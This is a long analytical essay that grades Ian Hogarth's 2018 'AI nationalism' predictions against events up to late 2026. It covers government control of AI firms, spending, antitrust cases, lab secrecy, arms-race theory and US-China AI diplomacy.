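No government had nationalised a leading AI company by December 2026, but some had bought shares in technology companies. Hogarth mentioned talk of the Chinese state taking 1% stakes in its technology companies, and in April 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. These stakes mainly give officials a say over online content. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of Intel, without a board seat, for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel had been promised but not yet paid. Intel is a struggling chipmaker with a small share of the AI market, so the purchase was closer to a rescue of American manufacturing than to an attempt to take control of AI.

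The US government came closer to controlling AI companies in 2026, without owning them. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order says it does not create one. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to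 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Fear of misuse seems to have motivated the June withdrawal. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reed (2026) a week later that officials worried about the hacking ability of one of the models, Claude Fable, and about users getting past its safeguards. This motive is quite different from protecting a domestic champion, but it fits Hogarth's broader idea that governments would come to treat AI as too important to leave to companies.

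Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits his forecast less well. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood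 in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Hogarth anticipated that companies and states might clash, and described Google's 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested. But he lists government purchasing as a way to strengthen a national champion, and here the Pentagon used it to punish one.

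Claim 3, on blocked deals and nationalisation, is rated partly correct. Governments began to question AI takeovers, and several stopped deals. Within the five years, though, the largest deal to collapse did so mostly over competition concerns, the best AI example was a university licence, and Britain often chose not to intervene when it had the power to. The strongest evidence came later, in 2026. Full marks required nationalisation, which has not happened anywhere.

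### Who paid for the growth

Hogarth asked what would happen if Britain spent something like its £45 billion annual defence budget on AI, instead of about £500 million over several years. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, set up to back domestic AI, has £500 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026). That equals the entire national commitment Hogarth found inadequate. The 2025 spending review gave the government's AI plan a total of about £2 billion over several years.

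| Spender | Around the time of the essay | More recently | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, unclassified AI research | $1.2 billion (2016) | Roughly $3 billion a year | 2–3 times |
| British government, multi-year AI plans | About £500 million | About £2 billion | 4 times |
| Chinese government | $2–8.4 billion (2018, research) | About $56 billion (2025, capital spending) | 7–28 times |
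| Large technology companies | $20–30 billion (2016, AI) | $490–520 billion (2026, all capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) | 16–26 times |

The rows measure different things, and even the figures within each of the last two rows are not directly comparable. The Chinese figures are outside estimates, the first from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the second from Bank of America. The company total for 2026 adds up forecasts made early in the year, which cover spending on warehouses and other assets as well as AI data centres. It leaves out Microsoft, one of the biggest spenders.

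A broader definition of public spending would make Hogarth's forecast look more accurate. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, which would exceed the American threshold of $12 billion by itself, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. American tax law also lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, so the Treasury bears some of the cost of their data centres.

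Even so, claim 4 is a miss for the United States and Britain. It may be a late hit for China, where Bank of America expected the state to provide more than half of AI capital spending in 2025. Overall it is a miss, because the clearest growth in the years to 2023 was private. Total investment still seems to have grown more than tenfold. Hogarth had thought this could happen if governments acted as they had for the Manhattan Project, but it was companies that did it, because they expected to make money.

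That changes the prospects of smaller countries, which Hogarth thought could afford to compete on compute. Leicht estimated that a competitive model built by a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. Three American companies planned to spend about $500 billion in 2026 alone. Leicht told Reed that the allies could afford the project together, but that probably no treasury would pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and would need American chips.

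### The antitrust cases

Hogarth predicted that American antitrust action against Google and Amazon "will not materialise", because the US government would care more about strengthening its position against China. Such action began two years and four months after his essay appeared.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | No break-up, September 2025 |
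| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly, April 2025 | No break-up, September 2026 |
| Amazon, online retail | September 2023 | None yet | Trial set for 29 March 2027 |

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over search on 20 October 2020, according to Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. The Trump administration, which was also fighting a trade war with China, brought the case. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its monopoly by paying phone makers, browser developers and others to make its search engine the default. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once and perhaps its Android operating system later. Mehta refused, but he banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

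In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also refused to break up Google. She ordered it to make its tools work with rival products and give publishers more data about advertising auctions (TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). The FTC's case against Amazon has yet to reach trial. Both sides have filed their final pretrial answers (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), but in October they were still arguing over whether to keep the March trial date (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). At the end of August 2026, the FTC and 22 states brought another suit, alleging that Amazon had secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*).

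Hogarth's best defence is that he wrote "for now" and was really worried about a break-up. The passage quotes Mark Zuckerberg's argument, in notes for a Senate hearing, that breaking up American technology companies would strengthen Chinese ones. On that reading, Hogarth looks prescient. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American enforcers have tried three times to break up big technology companies, twice with Google and once with Meta, and lost every time.

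The defence fails because his reason was that Washington would hold back, and it did not. The Justice Department asked for Google to be broken up under presidents of both parties. In July 2026 it told an appeals court that Mehta's remedies were too weak because they let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google is appealing against the monopoly verdict itself, and the two sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

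It was the judges who declined to order breakups, and China was not among their main reasons. Judge Mehta rejected a sale of Chrome because he thought the government had not shown a strong enough link between Google's conduct and its monopoly, Chrome lay outside the conduct at issue, and a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025).

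ABA Journal's *Judge bars Google from exclusive search deals* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked the Trump administration for lighter regulation so that American companies could win the technological race against China. Critics replied that the companies were exaggerating the threat from China to escape antitrust enforcement. The government continued its antitrust cases.

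AI did help Google in another way, by bringing new commercial competitors, most of them American. Google kept its businesses partly for that reason. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, because products such as ChatGPT might finally threaten Google's hold on search. Brinkema thought AI might disrupt the advertising business before a lengthy break-up was complete.

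Claim 5 was therefore clearly wrong. If "for now" meant only the next year or two, the prediction was true but gave readers very little information.

### Who still publishes

In 2018 the leading American laboratories published much of what made their systems work. OpenAI released the first GPT that June with a paper, code and trained parameters, and Google did the same in October with BERT, another language model.

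By March 2023 this had changed. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. In September 2024 OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, again citing competitive advantage as one reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was also holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

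Chinese laboratories, by contrast, have become more open. DeepSeek published its methods and its models' parameters, though not its training data. Alibaba and Moonshot have also released the parameters of many of their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that openness attracts talented researchers. Giving models away is also a sensible way for a less famous company to win users. Hogarth feared that secrecy would create "a Cold War dynamic" and reward the largest companies and states. The Chinese releases work against that outcome because small companies anywhere can build on them.

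Rivalry with China may have pushed some American companies towards openness. The State of AI Report counts as correct its 2025 prediction that a major laboratory would return to open models to win over the Trump administration. It cites releases by Nvidia and the smaller company Poolside, a promise from Reflection, and lobbying by larger laboratories. That is good evidence of renewed interest in open models, but not of the motive. Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason to release them, because people who run open models need chips.

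Laboratories have become more secretive mostly for commercial reasons, with safety a secondary one. National security has mattered less for publication so far, though worries about Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models give laboratories another reason to hide how those models reason. Claim 6 is rated "partial". As Hogarth predicted, leading laboratories stopped sharing some key research, and they did so well within five years. OpenAI cited misuse for GPT-2 in 2019 and safety for GPT-4, which technically meets the test. But Hogarth expected fear of malicious actors to be the main cause, and for the most valuable research it has mostly been fear of competitors.

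## Whether it is an arms race, and whether it is a race to AGI

Commercial competition explains most of the secrecy at AI laboratories and could explain most of the race as well. Hogarth used "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech for the contest between states. International relations scholars use the term more strictly, for a build-up in which each side arms because the other does.

### What a race would look like

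In a widely used 1979 definition, the political scientist Michael Wallace described an arms race as two or more countries raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, rather than domestic politics. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10%, sometimes reaching 20 to 25%.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied the causes of war, had earlier put the idea into an equation:

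dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x and y are the two sides' efforts, and dx/dt is how fast the first side's effort changes. k measures how strongly that side reacts to its rival, a measures how much cost limits its effort, and g is any motive unrelated to the rival. The second side has the same equation with x and y swapped.

Suppose the two sides are identical, with a = 0.2 and g = 2. If k is smaller than a, each side's effort settles at g / (a − k). That is 2 / 0.2 = 10 if neither side reacts to the other (k = 0), and 2 / 0.1 = 20 if k = 0.1. Once k reaches 0.2, the reaction cancels the restraining effect of cost, and effort grows without limit.

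A climb from 10 to 20 on both sides doesn't prove that they are racing. Even if neither side reacts to the other, the same climb happens if g doubles to 4, perhaps because both countries discover that AI is profitable. Showing a race requires evidence that one side acted because of the other, such as its stated reasons or the timing of its decisions.

That evidence exists for chips. Washington cited China's military use of AI as its reason for the 2022 export controls, and Beijing answered later American controls with its own controls on minerals, in one case within a day. Richardson's equation doesn't describe this reaction very well, because a country that imposes export controls mainly raises its rival's costs instead of increasing its own effort. The controls may also make the rival more eager to build its own chips.

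### How much of the contest is military

Military spending on AI does not meet Wallace's test for an arms race. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied the test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was about 1%, and that the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter.

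Scharre thinks the two militaries are competing to adopt AI, and that access to the best models matters much less. He supposed that Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months behind American ones. But he thought the US military was at least five years behind the frontier, so a one-year lead in American laboratories gave it almost no military advantage.

Defenders of the term "arms race" can point to how fast military AI spending has grown rather than how large it is. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31% a year, far above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace measured whole defence budgets, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly when it starts small.

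In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the writer and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) makes a stronger case for a military contest. Ukraine produces and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and relies heavily on AI to find targets. Drones now cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties. Ferguson expects AI to control most weapons, because people can't direct hundreds of thousands of drones a day or react in time to an attack by 10,000. He expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon planned in December 2025 for 300,000 by 2027.

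This is good evidence that AI matters in war, but weaker evidence of an arms race between the United States and China. Ferguson complains that Washington has failed to react to China, which in Richardson's terms means that the American k is too low. Also, many of the Chinese drones are presumably for civilian buyers.

Russia and Ukraine fit the definition better, although they are already at war and scholars usually apply the term to peacetime. Three months after Hogarth's essay, CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races instead of a single one between the United States and China. For military AI, that looks like the better forecast.

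Scharre still sees danger in the rivalry. He calls it a security dilemma, meaning that steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. If one army lets machines decide because they are faster, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, and all of them could lose control of how a war escalates.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the race is mostly talk. Kerry Mackereth, writing for the AI Now Institute, describes arms-race rhetoric as the main form of AI nationalism. Her leading example is the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The commission wrote in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China.

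*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as saying that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues that a race needs two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people who tell it stand to gain from it.

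In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. This account comes from the New Yorker, as cited in Transformer. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so the two writers are not independent sources.

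Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that the story will come true, and Richardson's equation shows how it could. Suppose China ignores the United States and its effort stays at 10, but Washington believes it is 20. With k = 0.1, American effort settles at (0.1 × 20 + 2) / 0.2 = 20. If China then begins to react to the United States with the same k, its effort also rises to 20, the level Washington had wrongly assumed.

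Something like this may already have happened. Schmidt's commission recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and Washington imposed them the following year. In 2024 another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and its first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

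The United States and China are in an AI arms race by Hogarth's looser definition, but not by the strict one. The evidence for a race is clearest in chips, where each government has acted in response to the other.

### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington use "the race" more specifically to mean a race to build AGI. They think the first country to do so could gain a lasting advantage over all the others. According to Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

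American officials have not been consistent about whether the race is to AGI. Several senior members of the Biden administration took the AGI race seriously. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the idea that AGI would arrive soon was a harmful distraction and had been "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning, which helps explain the administration's decisions on the H20 and H200 chips. By autumn 2026 the administration preferred to call the technology "super intelligence".

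Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. The AI Plus policy contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and in the five-year plan published in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", and China's economic planners compare AI with electricity and the steam engine. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require.

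Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have said much the same. These companies have far less money to pursue it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer's article appeared, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to build AGI, and some prominent ones think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

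There is some evidence that Beijing wants AGI as well. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. A government that wanted AGI for military reasons might also keep quiet about it, so its published plans aren't conclusive. Low spending is ambiguous too, because American controls have kept Chinese companies short of chips, and in Richardson's equation a large value of a can keep spending low even when the motive is strong.

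Beijing's decision to hold back most H200 imports reveals more about its aims. If it thought AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate the world, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. Most likely, Beijing mainly wants AI used throughout the economy, while some Chinese companies want AGI and the state is happy to let them try.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly think it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US has not consistently raced either. They argue against racing, so they have a reason to prefer this conclusion, but the chip decisions on both sides support it.

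Experts also disagree about what the winner would get. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a country with AGI could not safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because it could never test the attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, a country could survive finishing second, and the case for racing is much weaker. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that governments act on what they believe, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could still start a war.

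### Whether rivalry has made AI faster

Claim 8 was that the race would "potentially" speed up AI. Progress since 2018 has been very fast, but mostly because of competition between companies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to bring out a rival. Neither company was reacting to China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between about five companies and one between the two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

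Chinese competition has had some effect. When DeepSeek's R1 shook the markets in January 2025, Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, though he was responding to a Chinese company, not the Chinese state. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed and that its backers justified by the need to stay competitive. They also expected to profit from it, so it is hard to know how much smaller it would have been without China.

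State rivalry has slowed AI down as well, by leaving Chinese laboratories short of chips.

Rivalry may have had more influence by discouraging governments from slowing AI down. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The campaign warned on its website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons.

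On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed an order on government reviews of new models, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version twelve days later. The reviews were voluntary, and the California bill required testing rather than a pause, so neither decision is likely to have sped up AI by much.

Claim 8 is unproven. Rivalry has probably pushed American companies a little and held Chinese ones back, but nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger.

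By 2023 Hogarth himself was more worried about companies. His Financial Times essay that April, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, described a few companies, led by OpenAI and DeepMind, racing towards a technology they did not know how to control. His 2018 essay had already put the big technology companies ahead of any state in expertise, so this was a change of emphasis more than a reversal. But he now wanted governments to step in and slow AI development, whereas in 2018 he had expected competition between them to speed it up.

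### How AI ranks among government priorities

Claim 7, that AI would become the most important area of government policy, was clearly wrong. In the years to June 2023, governments gave more attention and money to the pandemic, the land war in Europe and high inflation than to AI. Hogarth had warned that a crisis such as Brexit could distract leaders from AI, but he did not lower his forecast to allow for that risk.

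AI is still far from being a top budget priority. Washington spends roughly $3 billion a year on unclassified AI research, less than half of one percent of what it spends on defence. According to Niall Ferguson, the federal centre that tests advanced models has a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher. He also cites a poll in which 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated. The poll shows wide concern, but not that voters put AI ahead of prices or healthcare.

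Eight years after the essay, leaders do spend more time on AI, but it is still one of many subjects they deal with. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the public focus was on trade, Taiwan and the war in Iran. Neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Six months later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

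### Talks and treaties

Hogarth's last claim was that cooperation would follow the nationalism, and he later had a chance to work on that cooperation himself. In June 2023 the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, with £100 million to spend. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. That month Britain also held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks. Britain had gained the "credible seat at the table" that Hogarth wanted for it, without owning a domestic champion.

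American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration had held no AI dialogue with China when officials began planning one in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

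At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

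Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions", which could leave out many drone strikes. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

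Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has also been building its own group of countries, and in July it announced AI partnerships with 28 of them, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

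Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a smaller "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as running them on separate hardware. Such a cartel would be far from the global public good Hogarth had in mind.

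Claim 9 has not come true, though it has no deadline and the talks of 2026 are a small step towards it. An incident channel and a promise about military decisions may make the rivalry safer, but companies and rival states would still control AI. In 2018 Hogarth gave OpenAI as his example of progress towards shared ownership because it was a non-profit, but in October 2025 it turned its main business into a for-profit corporation.
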